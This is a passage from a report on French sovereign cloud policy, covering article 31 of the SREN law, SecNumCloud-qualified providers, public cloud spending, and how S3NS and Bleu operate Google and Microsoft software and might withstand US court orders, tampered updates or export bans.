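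Sources also differ on which projects are eligible. Article 31 refers to projects under way when the article took effect, but Chatelain says the decree covers projects begun before the decree was published. The later date would make almost two more years of purchases eligible.

### The bill on local authorities

Article 31 does not cover town halls, départements or regions. In October 2025, Senator Dany Wattebled tabled a bill that would have required every public buyer to exclude foreign laws from its cloud contracts, regardless of the type of data.

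The Senate's law committee considered this too broad. European law and the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement limit public buyers' freedom to discriminate against suppliers by nationality, and security exceptions must be justified case by case. The committee also worried about cost and about small authorities' lack of expertise. The version the Senate passed on 17 December 2025 instead extended article 31 to larger local authorities, and only for sensitive data.

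A National Assembly committee rewrote the bill on 25 February 2026. The new version covers communes and several kinds of joint authority with more than 30,000 inhabitants, as well as the départements, regions and fire services. About 300 communes are that large. Latombe, who wrote the new version, estimated that these communes and joint authorities together contain a little over 80 percent of the population. Local authorities could postpone compliance for up to 18 months but would have to publish their reasons.

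Latombe hoped for final adoption of the bill by the end of April. Deputies were still filing amendments on 22 March. In one of these, *Amendement n°21*, Bazin, Bourgeaux and colleagues (2026) asked for a decree to clarify which local data counts as sensitive. In September OVHcloud still described the duty as covering only the state and its operators, which suggests the bill had not become law.

A company could still challenge the rule in court, even though the Commission did not object to the draft decree. Latombe therefore went too far when he argued that basing the bill on the SREN law removed any risk of a conflict with European law, because the Commission had already approved that law.

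### The national health data platform

The health data platform, the Health Data Hub, gives researchers access to medical data with direct identifiers removed. When the state set it up in 2019, the platform chose Microsoft's Azure cloud. Marcovitch said this gave it a working service within a few months, which was the main argument for the choice.

In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend Microsoft's hosting of the platform but accepted that American authorities might request the data. The next month the health minister promised to move the platform off Microsoft within two years, but it stayed. In December 2023 the CNIL reluctantly authorised the platform to store a new research database with Microsoft for three years, because no provider subject only to European law was judged able to meet the project's needs in time.

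Parliament responded by naming the platform in article 31, so the government could not leave it out of the decree. The February 2026 circular then set a deadline of the end of 2026 for moving to a qualified host. In July, Chatelain still listed the platform's use of Azure among the leading cases of exposure to American providers, but reported that the move off Azure was finally progressing under firmer government direction.

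The Court of Auditors concluded that Microsoft's better performance ultimately held the platform back. It thought a European service with fewer functions would probably have met less resistance and attracted more users. Nobody can test that claim, and such a service might have failed for technical reasons. But the delays are well documented, and the speed gained in 2019 did not lead to wide use.

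The case also shows how weak the rule was without a deadline. A minister's promise, years of criticism and a statute were not enough to move the platform. That also took a government deadline and improvements in qualified services.

### Which services have qualified

ANSSI's catalogue listed 17 qualified services from 10 companies in June 2026, according to Chatelain. At least four more have followed. If none has lapsed, the total in early December is at least 21. The qualified services include:

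- OVHcloud: Bare Metal Pod, which rents out whole physical servers, VMware on OVHcloud, and SNC Cloud Platform, a pay-as-you-go public cloud that qualified by 1 September 2026.
- S3NS: a cloud built on Google's technology, qualified in December 2025.
- Numspot: an infrastructure service, whose qualification LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026) reported on 1 September.
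- Orange Business: an addition to its existing qualified range in autumn 2026, on dedicated infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud*.
- Free Pro: Dedicated Secure Cloud, a private cloud from the business arm of the telecoms group iliad, reported on 1 December in Le Monde Informatique's *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé* (2026).
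- Outscale and Cloud Temple: further cloud services. Outscale belongs to the French software group Dassault Systèmes.
- Oodrive, Whaller, Index Education and Wimi: finished software, mainly for sharing files, working together and running schools.

Buyers have had much less choice in finished software than in infrastructure. In February 2026 only Oodrive, Whaller and Index Education had qualified software services, and Wimi joined them in May. A ministry seeking a derogation to keep an American office suite can therefore argue more easily that it has no acceptable alternative. The supply should grow, as ANSSI was examining 14 further applications in February.

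### How much the state spends

The best figures come from the public cloud contract run by UGAP, the central purchasing body. Orders through it rose from €20 million in 2022 to €84 million in 2025. The table combines Chatelain's figures for the hyperscalers with those in the government's answer to a question from another deputy, Duby-Muller (*Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*).

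| Orders through UGAP's cloud contract | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cloud services | €52 million | €84 million | 62% |
| SecNumCloud-qualified services | €20 million | €22 million | 10% |
| Hyperscalers | €12.9 million | €21.7 million | 68% |

Qualified services grew much more slowly than the market, so their share fell from 38 to 26 percent. In 2025 public bodies spent almost as much on the hyperscalers as on qualified services. Most of the hyperscalers' increase came from a single €7 million order for AWS services, spread over several years. European suppliers took 69 percent of all orders, so they sold about €36 million of services without the qualification.

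The scheme has done better in central government, where the doctrine applies most directly. European suppliers received 99 percent of central government's orders in 2025, and suppliers with a SecNumCloud qualification received about half. The hyperscalers' share of the whole contract fell from 45 percent in 2022 to about 25 percent in 2025. Octave Klaba, the head of OVHcloud, told Chatelain's inquiry that public purchasing had improved over the past three years, partly because of SecNumCloud.

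Qualified cloud is still growing by small amounts. Divided among the ten companies in the June catalogue, €22 million comes to little more than €2 million each. The spending that European suppliers would like to win is much larger. Chatelain estimated that public administrations spend €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers, and that alternatives already exist for €1 billion of it.

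These figures leave out direct purchases, orders through other purchasing bodies and most finished software that comes with its own hosting. They also end before the decree and the August order, so they reflect only the effect of the circulars, not yet that of the binding rule.

### Why uptake has been limited

One reason is that a qualified commercial cloud costs 25 to 45 percent more than traditional hosting, according to the Court of Auditors, not counting the cost of moving existing applications. Marcovitch added that qualified providers offer a narrower range of services than the hyperscalers. The court advised public services to buy only the performance they need rather than try to match the most advanced technology on the market.

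Budget rules also discourage moving to the cloud. An operator that replaces its own servers with a cloud subscription must pay from its running-cost budget instead of its investment budget, and it cannot transfer money between the two. Only 14 percent of the state's operators ordered anything through the UGAP cloud contract in 2024.

The most security-conscious bodies prefer to avoid commercial clouds. General Marc Boget, who heads the digital agency of the police and gendarmerie, said that even a qualified provider cannot match the security of gendarmes running servers in their own barracks. The tax authority keeps nearly all its data, including non-sensitive data, in its own data centres. Qualified clouds therefore compete with in-house hosting for the most sensitive data and with cheaper commercial services for the rest.

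The state has two shared clouds, Nubo, built by the finance ministry, and Pi, built by the interior ministry. Together they cost about €55 million over nine years, but few other ministries use them. The court blamed a limited range of services, too little investment and prices above the real cost, and recommended bringing the two clouds closer together.

### Who still uses American services

In central government, the social affairs ministries, the justice ministry and the culture ministry use the cloud version of Microsoft's Office 365 for data that meets both tests in article 31. They rely on derogations from the cloud doctrine and say that no European alternative was ready. In 2025, the social affairs ministries compared two replacements. Bleu would let staff keep Microsoft's software, while La Suite, a set of tools from Dinum, would remove the dependence on Microsoft but require staff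 to change how they work.

Other bodies decided differently about the same software. The education ministry installs Office on its own machines and does not use Microsoft's cloud. Inserm, the national medical research institute, has its Microsoft email hosted in France outside Azure, which nearly doubles the bill.

Some of the heaviest users of American clouds say the law does not apply to them. Cnaf, the family benefits fund, is not subject to article 31, although some of its data meets both of the article's tests. It spent nearly 98 percent of its cloud budget with American hosts, and its 2025 bill for outsourced services, mainly from Oracle and Microsoft, was €15 million. Cnaf chose Oracle in 2016, when SecNumCloud was new and no qualified service existed, and is now preparing to leave. France Travail, the public employment service, spent 83 percent of its 2025 cloud budget with three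 American suppliers, mostly ServiceNow. It accepts that some of the data is personal but considers that data outside article 31.

A body can also break the rule without using an American company. The state's purchasing platform, Place, runs on an unqualified OVHcloud service even though its data falls under article 31. The agency in charge plans to move it to a qualified service by mid-2027. American authorities have less power over this data than over files at Microsoft, so counting breaches of article 31 would overstate the exposure to US law.

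A larger gap is that Article 31 does not list state-owned companies. Chatelain found that these companies systematically use non-European clouds. Their industrial control systems, however, generally come from European suppliers and run on dedicated infrastructure. Duby-Muller had asked the government what it would do about public companies moving to American platforms. In reply, the government described the rules for the state and its operators but announced no new duty for these companies.

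Public bodies are now making similar choices about AI. Chatelain found Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models in use across several ministries, the social security funds and France Travail. The ecology ministry spent nearly €1 million building a portal that offers staff several models, depending on how sensitive their data is. For sensitive data, it recommends a model from the French company Mistral that runs on Outscale's qualified cloud.

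## How do S3NS and Bleu run American software under French control?

S3NS and Bleu are French cloud companies that run American software in data centres in France. S3NS uses Google's technology and belongs to the Thales group. Bleu uses Microsoft's technology and belongs in equal shares to Orange, a telecoms company, and Capgemini, an IT services company. Google and Microsoft supply the software and its updates, while S3NS and Bleu run the machines, employ the administrators and sign the contracts with customers.

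This division of work follows from SecNumCloud, which limits how much of a cloud provider a non-European company may own but accepts such a company as a supplier if it cannot reach the data or stop the service. S3NS qualified in December 2025. Bleu became generally available in October 2026 but apparently has not qualified yet.

### Who owns S3NS

Thales' press release *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* describes S3NS as "entirely controlled by Thales". An article on the group's website, *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, calls it a joint venture between Thales and Google. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a parent can control a company in which someone else holds a minority stake.

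Google's stake in S3NS is not public, but SecNumCloud's ownership rules limit it. In *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*, a written question to the government published in July 2022, Latombe pointed out that S3NS had €10,000 in capital and Thales as its only shareholder, although the partners had announced a joint venture. He worried that Google might gain control in practice, which would bring S3NS under the CLOUD Act. The government replied eleven months later, listing SecNumCloud's ownership caps but not Google's share.

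S3NS has since met those caps, so Google holds between 0 and 24 percent. Google also has no contractual veto and cannot appoint most of the board. *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*, which the market research firm Forrester published before the qualification, describes both Thales and Google as observers without voting rights in the governance of S3NS. That cannot be right for Thales if it controls the company, but it is plausible for Google.

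### How S3NS keeps its cloud separate from Google's

Google writes and operates the software in its ordinary cloud. For S3NS, Google provides the software, including the analytics and AI components, but S3NS operates and secures the data centres, which are in the Paris region, according to Forrester. S3NS has nearly 200 employees in France, and Thales says only they manage the service.

A cloud region normally relies on its provider's central systems, so moving the software to another building does not make it independent. Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, says Google helped the company break every possible dependency on the rest of Google's environment. Thales calls the result the world's first Google Cloud region that another company operates autonomously. Forrester reports that S3NS is completely disconnected from the internet and the public cloud. This presumably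 refers to the systems that administrators use to run the cloud, since customers still need to reach their applications.

A security team at S3NS and another at Thales watch for abnormal behaviour. Both teams belong to the same group, so customers rely on ANSSI's evaluation and the yearly audits for an independent view.

Thales does not specify who holds the encryption keys. Forrester reports that S3NS encrypts data in storage and in transit, and Vuillard says S3NS controls who can access it. SecNumCloud requires that a foreign supplier be technically unable to obtain customers' data, so Google cannot hold keys that would decrypt it. S3NS itself can probably access some of the data, so customers who do not add their own encryption have to trust Thales much as Google's ordinary customers have to trust Google.

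### How a Google update reaches customers

Updates are the main way in which Google can still affect the service. S3NS runs two separate cloud environments, one for quarantine, which contains no customer data, and one for production, where customers work. According to Vuillard, an update goes through the following steps:

1. Google releases the update, and S3NS intercepts it and redirects it to quarantine.
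2. Automated tools open each binary, the compiled file that the machine actually runs, and check it against a series of security criteria.
3. S3NS observes how the new version behaves and compares it with the previous one.
4. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the production environment.

S3NS also has access to Google's source code, which Thales describes as rare openness for a cloud provider. Checking the binaries is still useful, because a compiled program can differ from the source code its supplier has shown.

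S3NS updates an average of five million system components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. Its staff could not read that much code, so they rely on automated tools and on identifying what has changed to inspect the updates.

Latombe had raised this problem in 2022. The plan at the time reportedly gave Thales three days to check new software before releasing it to customers. Latombe thought this was far too short if Google delivered several months of work by hundreds of engineers at once. He also asked how Thales would find a backdoor, a hidden way for US agencies to reach the data. The government's reply addressed neither point.

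Automated comparison is a reasonable way to handle the volume of updates. It should catch, for example, a program that suddenly tries to contact an outside server, but it is less likely to catch a hidden function that stays inactive during the tests. Outsiders cannot judge how well the tools work, because ANSSI's evaluation report is confidential.

### What ANSSI qualified

ANSSI issued its decision on 17 December 2025 to Thales Cloud Sécurisé, which provides the service under the S3NS name. The decision covers infrastructure, platform and container services. A container packages an application with everything it needs to run, so the customer can easily move it between machines. The decision does not cover finished software, such as Google's email and word processing.

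The conditions are light. The provider must keep the commitments that apply to every qualified service, and an annex on conditions of use only recommends that customers follow the security advice in the standard. None of the conditions mentions Google, whose role falls under the general rules for suppliers.

The qualification, which applies to the service Thales markets as PREMI3NS, also does not cover everything that S3NS has sold. Before its own data centres were ready, S3NS offered a transitional service in data centres used by Google. Latombe objected that the partners were advertising a future trusted cloud to persuade customers to sign up for Google's existing cloud, which lacked SecNumCloud's guarantees.

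### Who controls Bleu

Bleu's ownership is better documented, because Orange and Capgemini needed the European Commission's approval to create a joint venture of this size. The European Commission's *Case M.10855* (2023) cleared it on 12 June 2023. Orange and Capgemini each own 50 percent of the capital and votes, and each can veto the budget, the business plan and the choice of senior managers.

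The Commission also concluded that Microsoft would not have decisive influence over Bleu. Microsoft owns no shares in the company, although SecNumCloud would have let it hold up to 24 percent. It also has no seat on the board and no say in Bleu's budget, investments or management. Bleu owns and operates the infrastructure, hires its own staff and sets its own prices.

Microsoft's power over Bleu comes from the licence to its technology, which the Commission called indispensable for Bleu to operate. The Commission reasoned that Microsoft could not influence Bleu by threatening not to renew the licence, because its term would be long. The published decision omits the exact length.

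This finding is limited evidence of independence. The Commission relied on a term sheet, a summary of what the companies intended to agree, and partly on what Orange and Capgemini told it. It was also applying merger law, which concerns who can steer a company's business. The finding therefore doesn't establish whether Bleu could keep running if the US government ordered Microsoft to stop supplying it.

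Under Microsoft's licence, Bleu can serve only French public or private bodies that count as operators of vital importance or of essential services, legal categories for organisations such as energy suppliers and hospitals. S3NS has no comparable restriction, and its early customers include the holiday company Club Med. Bleu's potential market may grow because NIS2, a new EU cybersecurity directive, replaces the essential services category with a wider one. Orange Business' *Cloud de confiance*, a guide for customers moving to Bleu, estimates that the directive will affect about 15,000 organisations in France. Whether Microsoft's licence will follow the wider definition is not public.

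### How Bleu runs Microsoft's software

The guide describes two data centres in France, each in its own region and separate from Microsoft's Azure regions, with two more to follow. Three fibre links, all on French territory, connect each data centre by different routes. Bleu's staff work around the clock from two operations centres, near Paris and Rennes. They maintain the hardware, run the services and networks, support customers and monitor security. Customers sign contracts under French law.

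Bleu has disclosed much less than S3NS about updates. Orange (2022) promised regular updates so that customers would benefit from Microsoft's innovations, but did not explain how Bleu would inspect them. To qualify, Bleu will have to meet SecNumCloud's rule on incoming software, but within that rule it might inspect updates more or less closely than S3NS does.

Orange Business also offers customers ANSSI-certified equipment that encrypts traffic between their offices and Bleu's data centres, so Orange cannot read the traffic it carries. This encryption does not hide the data from Bleu once it arrives.

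The guide says that Bleu guarantees immunity from the CLOUD Act and FISA, but acknowledges that Bleu's qualification was still under way. The claim was therefore a sales promise at that stage, since ANSSI had not yet confirmed that Bleu met the immunity requirement. Even after ANSSI's confirmation, the legal argument for immunity would need testing.

### Promised and actual dates

Both companies opened later than planned, Bleu by about two years.

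| Step | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|
| Company created | 2022 | January 2024 |
| Planned opening | Second half of 2024 at the earliest | 2024 |
| Generally available | By December 2025 | October 2026 |
| Planned qualification | By September 2025 | 2025, later the first half of 2026 |
| Actual qualification | 17 December 2025 | None known by early December 2026 |

Thales said S3NS had kept its promise to deliver within three years of its creation. But the company already existed when Latombe asked about it in July 2022, so delivery took at least three years and five months.

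Bleu has waited longer. Capgemini and Orange (2021) announced it in May 2021, the same month the government presented its national cloud strategy and the *cloud de confiance* ("trusted cloud") label. Guillaume Poupard, then head of ANSSI, welcomed the project in the announcement, ten months before ANSSI published the ownership rules that Bleu would have to meet. The companies formally notified the Commission of the joint venture only in May 2023, and the Commission cleared it in six weeks, so the merger review itself explains little of the delay.

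In January 2024 Orange (2024) said the first services would go live from the end of that year and that Bleu aimed to qualify in 2025. The announcement also described Bleu as "now fully operational", but the company had only started preparing customers for a platform that did not yet exist. The expected qualification date later moved to the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*.

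*Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported on 22 October that Bleu had become generally available with several dozen services. General availability means that the company has decided to sell a finished product, whereas ANSSI decides whether to qualify it. There is no sign that ANSSI had qualified any of Bleu's services by early December. Three days before Clapaud's article, LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance* (2026) still described Bleu as a future trusted cloud. The French trade press reported several other companies' qualifications during the autumn, and would very likely have reported one for Microsoft's software.

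Until Bleu qualifies, a ministry cannot use it to comply with article 31 of the SREN law. This particularly affects the social affairs ministries, which have considered moving to Bleu.

The delays also cast doubt on Orange and Capgemini's 2023 argument to the Commission that an ordinary cloud provider could easily start offering a sovereign cloud because the two are technically much the same. Their own project had the software from the start and still needed more than five years to reach general availability.

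### What customers give up

S3NS offers fewer services than Google Cloud. Its SecNumCloud qualification covers more than twenty, including virtual machines, storage, databases, Google's Kubernetes service for managing containers, and BigQuery for analysing large amounts of data. Thales calls this the widest range of any cloud qualified under version 3.2 of the standard. New Google features arrive after what Forrester describes as a slight delay, while S3NS checks that they meet the standard.

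Bleu wants to offer all of Azure and Microsoft 365 with the same service guarantees as Microsoft. According to Clapaud, Bleu expected to have about a hundred services by the end of 2026. Its main attraction for many public bodies is Microsoft 365, because S3NS has no qualified office suite.

Moving to Bleu is a substantial project even for an organisation that already uses Microsoft's products. Bleu's preparation programme has about forty technical and organisational steps. Orange Business expects most customers to keep using Microsoft's public cloud as well, so they would manage two separate Microsoft environments (tenants). The security advice for a single Microsoft 365 tenant includes more than 200 recommendations and involves over a thousand settings. One large French bank is moving 80,000 users from Skype to Teams on Bleu while keeping some of its systems in Microsoft's cloud and others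 on its own machines.

This mixed use weakens the protection, because data that an employee saves in the ordinary Microsoft tenant remains within reach of US law even if the customer also pays for Bleu. The customer has to decide which data belongs where and make sure staff follow that decision.

Thales's announcements and Orange Business's guide do not include prices. The Court of Auditors' estimate of the extra cost of qualified clouds is only a rough indication, because it does not compare them with Google's or Microsoft's ordinary services. A local operator is likely to charge more than its supplier because it has to pay for the American technology as well as separate data centres, staff and inspections, and it spreads those costs over far fewer customers.

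The customers named so far suggest that some companies want protection even when the law doesn't require it. About thirty organisations tested S3NS before it qualified. Thales named some of them, including the insurers MGEN and Matmut, the financial company Qonto and the state-owned electricity company EDF, which chose S3NS for strategic data. Thales also uses the service for its own engineering. Forrester mentions public sector customers, but Thales did not name a ministry.

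Orange Business has been more cautious with Bleu. According to Converge Digest, it analysed more than 400 applications and began moving 70 percent of its internal IT to Bleu, but decided to keep critical data on its own cloud, Cloud Avenue. Bleu had passed only an early milestone in ANSSI's process at the time, so the decision may have had more to do with the missing qualification than with Microsoft's technology.

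### When AI services arrive

S3NS's service did not include generative AI when it qualified. In December 2025 Thales said S3NS was preparing to add it in the coming months, but did not give a date, name any models or say whether customers would get Vertex AI, Google's platform for using and adapting AI models. Customers who need a qualified service for AI have other options, such as Mistral's model on Outscale's cloud.

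Adding a model such as Google's Gemini is harder than adding a database. In the ordinary cloud, customers send questions to a model that runs on Google's machines. S3NS could not pass those questions to Google, because they contain customer data that Google must be unable to obtain. The model would have to run in S3NS's own data centres, so Google would have to deliver the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, to machines that another company operates.

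Each new version of the model would presumably go through quarantine too. But S3NS's tools for taking apart program files would reveal little about it, because a model's weights are not program instructions. S3NS could learn more by comparing the old and new versions' answers, but that would require different tests from those Vuillard describes.

On 15 October 2026 the American data management company Snowflake announced its "intention" to host its platform, including its Cortex AI service, with Bleu and Orange Business, LeMagIT reported. If the plan goes ahead, Snowflake will become another foreign supplier whose access Bleu must control.

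Microsoft has also announced AI features for the version of Azure that customers run on their own premises. Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l’IA dans Azure en local*, judged that these features help customers keep operating but leave them exposed to US law, and that Bleu remains the only sovereign option for Microsoft's technology in France.

### What Google and Microsoft gain

The American companies reach customers who would otherwise have to choose a European competitor, or who are legally required to use a qualified cloud. Those customers' staff and software also stay tied to the companies' technology. An organisation that builds its systems on BigQuery or Microsoft 365 would find it nearly as hard to switch from S3NS or Bleu to a different technology as to switch from Google or Microsoft.

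Microsoft's licence to Bleu protects Microsoft's main business. Bleu has exclusive rights to offer Azure and Microsoft 365, but only as sovereign services and only to eligible customers. Microsoft can still sell its ordinary cloud to everyone else, and to the same customers for their less sensitive data. In return, it cannot appoint a second French operator for these sovereign services, and it gives up control over Bleu's prices and investments.

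Google has made a different concession by opening its source code to S3NS and helping another company run Google's cloud without Google. Some of this work is reusable, since Google and Thales are now applying the model in Germany. Google's and Microsoft's earnings from their French partners are not public, so it is hard to tell how much pressure the threat of losing a qualification would put on them.

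### The German versions

Thales and Google announced their German cloud in May 2026. A new German company, fully owned and controlled by Thales, will operate it with local staff and management, according to *Thales & Google Cloud launch sovereign cloud in Germany* (Salivio, 2026). The service was available in preview at the time, with general availability planned for the end of 2026.

The German service is intended to meet C5, the German government's catalogue of cloud security criteria, and a newer framework, C3A. Thales also plans to seek SecNumCloud qualification and the German certifications for both regions. Customers will be able to keep a backup in the other country, so that a fire or power failure in one region does not stop their work. But both regions depend on Google's software, so the backup would protect customers less well against a faulty update or a halt in the software's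 supply.

Bleu's German counterpart is Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP that offers Microsoft's technology to public bodies. In November 2025, Delos Cloud (2025) announced an alliance with Bleu to cooperate on technology and operations in a major European crisis. It also signed an agreement with Microsoft to keep services going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe. The announcement does not explain what Microsoft must do in that case, or how it could do so if the sanctions forbade it, but it shows that Microsoft and a local operator took the risk of sanctions seriously enough to sign an agreement.

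## Would S3NS and Bleu withstand a US order or a halt in updates?

S3NS would probably withstand a US order for Google to hand over a customer's file, because Google does not control S3NS and should have no way to reach the data. A halt in updates would be more serious. S3NS could keep running without Google at first, but its software would become less secure, and nobody has shown how long it could safely continue. Bleu relies on a similar separation from Microsoft, but ANSSI had apparently not confirmed that separation by early December 2026.

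There is better evidence that S3NS and Bleu are protected against a US order than against a halt in updates. ANSSI has evaluated how S3NS separates itself from Google, although its report is confidential. No US court is known to have ruled on a cloud that a European company runs with American software. Neither operator has published the results of a long trial without updates.

### An order to Google for a file at S3NS

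Suppose a US judge orders Google to produce a file that a French ministry keeps with S3NS. The CLOUD Act covers data in Google's possession, custody or control. S3NS stores the file on its own machines, so Google has neither possession nor custody, and the case would depend on whether Google controls the file.

Google owns 5 percent of S3NS and has an observer's seat with no vote or veto, according to the sworn testimony of Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, Google Cloud's public affairs director, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Unlike a parent company that owns a subsidiary outright, a shareholder with 5 percent cannot order the managers to copy a customer's file, so the US order would most likely fail at this step.

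Some US courts also ask whether a company can obtain the data in practice. On Schrems's wider reading, any access would be enough. Under either test, the outcome would depend on the technical separation between Google and S3NS, and Google's small stake would not settle it. Google leaves its updates on a quarantine server and does not see what happens to them afterwards. Geraud de Lescazes compared S3NS to a house where Google may not enter or even ring the bell. Thales has also added security layers, which Google cannot access, around Google's software.

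Microsoft says this kind of separation defeats an order. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft cannot supply data that a customer keeps in a SecNumCloud-certified cloud. Chatelain also concluded that the only real guarantee is a provider subject solely to European law, as the local operators are meant to be.

The opposing argument is that a court could order the American company to bypass its own technical barriers. The journalist Mourad Krim, on whom Chatelain relied for this point, wrote that US courts can demand this if the ownership structure allows it, but Krim was writing about Amazon's European cloud, which Amazon owns. The argument is much weaker against S3NS, because Google would need the consent of a company it does not control.

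These opinions come from a member of parliament, a journalist and a company with an interest in the answer. Based on them, an ordinary order would probably fail, but a US judge would not have to follow them.

### A tampered update

The US government could instead ask Google to change the software it delivers, so that an update copies the file or creates a backdoor. Google would not need control over S3NS to do this, because S3NS would install the update itself.

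It is unclear whether US law allows such an order. FISA 702 obliges American providers to give the government the help it needs to collect communications, but it does not specify whether this includes sabotaging software for a foreign customer. In the best-known criminal case, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple in 2016 to write software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request, and no appeal court settled the question. An order against S3NS would go further than either request, since the American company would have to break into another company's systems in France.

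A tampered update would also have to get past S3NS's checks. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry under oath that French teams can inspect, test and verify each update and have access to the source code. He acknowledged that reading code does not reveal every vulnerability. A change that sent files to an outside address would probably fail, because SecNumCloud requires the operator to be able to inspect what leaves its infrastructure. A flaw that looked like an ordinary programming mistake would be more likely to get through, and an intelligence agency could exploit it later without further help from Google.

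Attackers already use this method elsewhere. Strubel said ANSSI increasingly deals with attacks that come through suppliers, and gave the example of Axios, an open-source component whose development community attackers had infiltrated. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this against S3NS, or that S3NS would catch a skilled attempt.

The file might be easier to steal from a user's computer than from S3NS. Strubel pointed out that S3NS checks Google's updates far more carefully than French administrations and companies check Microsoft's, which install almost automatically on their computers. If ministry staff open the file on a Windows laptop, a tampered Windows update could expose it even if S3NS protects its own copy well.

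### An order to Thales, Orange or Capgemini

US authorities could also bypass the American supplier. Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States, so a US court could try to compel them directly. The technical separation from Google or Microsoft would not help then, because the French operator runs the machines and can probably access some of the data.

Obtaining data through a US court order is harder, because the court would have to find that it had jurisdiction over the French company, or that the group's American subsidiary controlled data held in France. The Ontario order against OVHcloud shows that a judge may accept this kind of reasoning, even when French law forbids the company to comply.

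A French group might also comply under commercial pressure. For circumventing US embargoes, BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties in 2014 and Société Générale paid $1.3 billion in 2018. Chatelain notes that US jurisdiction in those cases came from payments in dollars, so they are not precedents for a file in a Paris data centre. The penalties still help to explain why French companies sometimes go further than US law requires, as AXA and MSH International did when they stopped reimbursing Guillou's medical costs. But the French state is Thales's largest shareholder and would presumably object if the group gave in.

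Scaleway tries to avoid this risk altogether. Its head, Damien Lucas, told the inquiry that the company has no subsidiaries, staff, or direct or indirect shareholders outside Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026). SecNumCloud does not require this. If it did, it would exclude S3NS and Bleu in their present form, as well as OVHcloud. OVHcloud's head said at the same hearing that a cloud company needs customers in many countries to pay for its investments.

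### What an export ban would stop

The second protection concerns continuity of service if the US Commerce Department forbids Google and Microsoft to send software, updates or technical support to France. Strubel says a foreign supplier cannot switch off a qualified cloud because the supplier has no role in running the service day to day. ANSSI's evaluation supports this claim for S3NS, but for Bleu the claim comes mainly from the companies involved. Philippe Limantour, the technology director of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Bleu has resilience plans and can serve, support and bill its customers without Microsoft.

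US sanctions against a single customer would have less effect than an export ban. Google was able to close its services to Guillou because it runs the accounts itself. S3NS and Bleu run their own customers' accounts, so they would have to decide whether to keep serving someone on the US sanctions list. Their owners' US business might influence that decision.

Google's and Microsoft's contracts with their French partners are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether S3NS and Bleu may keep using or modify the software if a US export ban stops deliveries. The European Commission's decision on Bleu refers only to a long licence term. US export rules can also continue to apply to American software after it has left the country. The US government could therefore try to forbid its further use, but would find that hard to enforce against a company in France.

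S3NS can read Google's source code, but to maintain the software, its engineers would also need the legal right to change the code, the tools to build it, and enough knowledge of how its parts fit together. When Chatelain asked Strubel whether the aim was for the French teams to be able to rebuild the software from the code, Strubel described how they inspect and test updates but did not claim that they could take over development.

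S3NS's ability to cope with an export ban also depends on how many engineers it has. Thales puts S3NS's entire staff at nearly 200, while OVHcloud has about 1,000 developers. Geraud de Lescazes presented S3NS's access to Google's research and development, without paying the billions it costs, as an advantage. After a ban, S3NS would lose that access and have to do part of the work itself. Thales could lend it engineers, but they would need time to learn Google's system.

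Some software contracts deal with this risk through escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier stops maintaining the product. No such arrangement is public for S3NS or Bleu. Microsoft gives ANSSI secure, read-only access to selected source code, but that access does not give Bleu the right or the ability to maintain the code.

### After a day, a month and a year

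On the first day of a US ban, S3NS customers should notice little. The data centres, administrators and encryption systems are in France, and S3NS says it has removed every dependency on Google's wider network. S3NS would lose new updates and Google's technical help. Customers who run other American software on S3NS might still have problems, because the ban could also stop that software's maker from supporting it.

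AI models could stay available after a US ban more easily at S3NS than in an American company's own cloud. Geraud de Lescazes expected S3NS to add Google's AI services before the end of 2026. S3NS would have the weights of any model already installed there, so it could keep running that model after a ban, but it would not receive new versions. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day of the US directive because Anthropic ran the models itself.

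After a month, security would be the main problem. Strubel said that 50,000 software vulnerabilities become public each year and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. That is about 4,000 a month across all software, and only some would affect S3NS or Bleu. According to Chatelain, ANSSI puts the average time before attackers exploit a new flaw at five days, while other specialists told the inquiry it was 24 hours.

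Google now finds and repairs critical flaws in its own software. After a ban, S3NS would have to do this itself. But much of the software in a modern cloud is open source, and repairs to it would generally remain available because US export rules do not normally cover published code. Limantour said two thirds of Microsoft's cloud services were open source. The most vulnerable parts would be those that only Google or Microsoft can repair.

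AI is shortening the time S3NS could run safely without Google's updates. Strubel told the inquiry that models are getting better at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. S3NS could use the same models to find and fix flaws in Google's code, if its licence allowed changes. But it might lose access to the strongest American models when it lost Google's updates. Strubel thought European companies could soon offer comparable tools for finding and fixing flaws, which would make this less of a problem.

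Estimates of how long a local operator could last differ widely:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thales, as reported by Google | S3NS would keep going for 12 months | A public promise |
| Limantour, Microsoft | It would take half-years, not days, for the risks to become serious | Other data centres that run without updates; he had no details of Bleu's set-up |
| Lucas, Scaleway | Doubts that a hybrid cloud could last a year | Scaleway makes 72 updates a day, some of them for security |
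| Strubel, ANSSI | No figure, but security would decline quickly | The number of new vulnerabilities and the speed of attacks |
| Chatelain | Doubts that an operator could guarantee the best security for six months | The inquiry's hearings |

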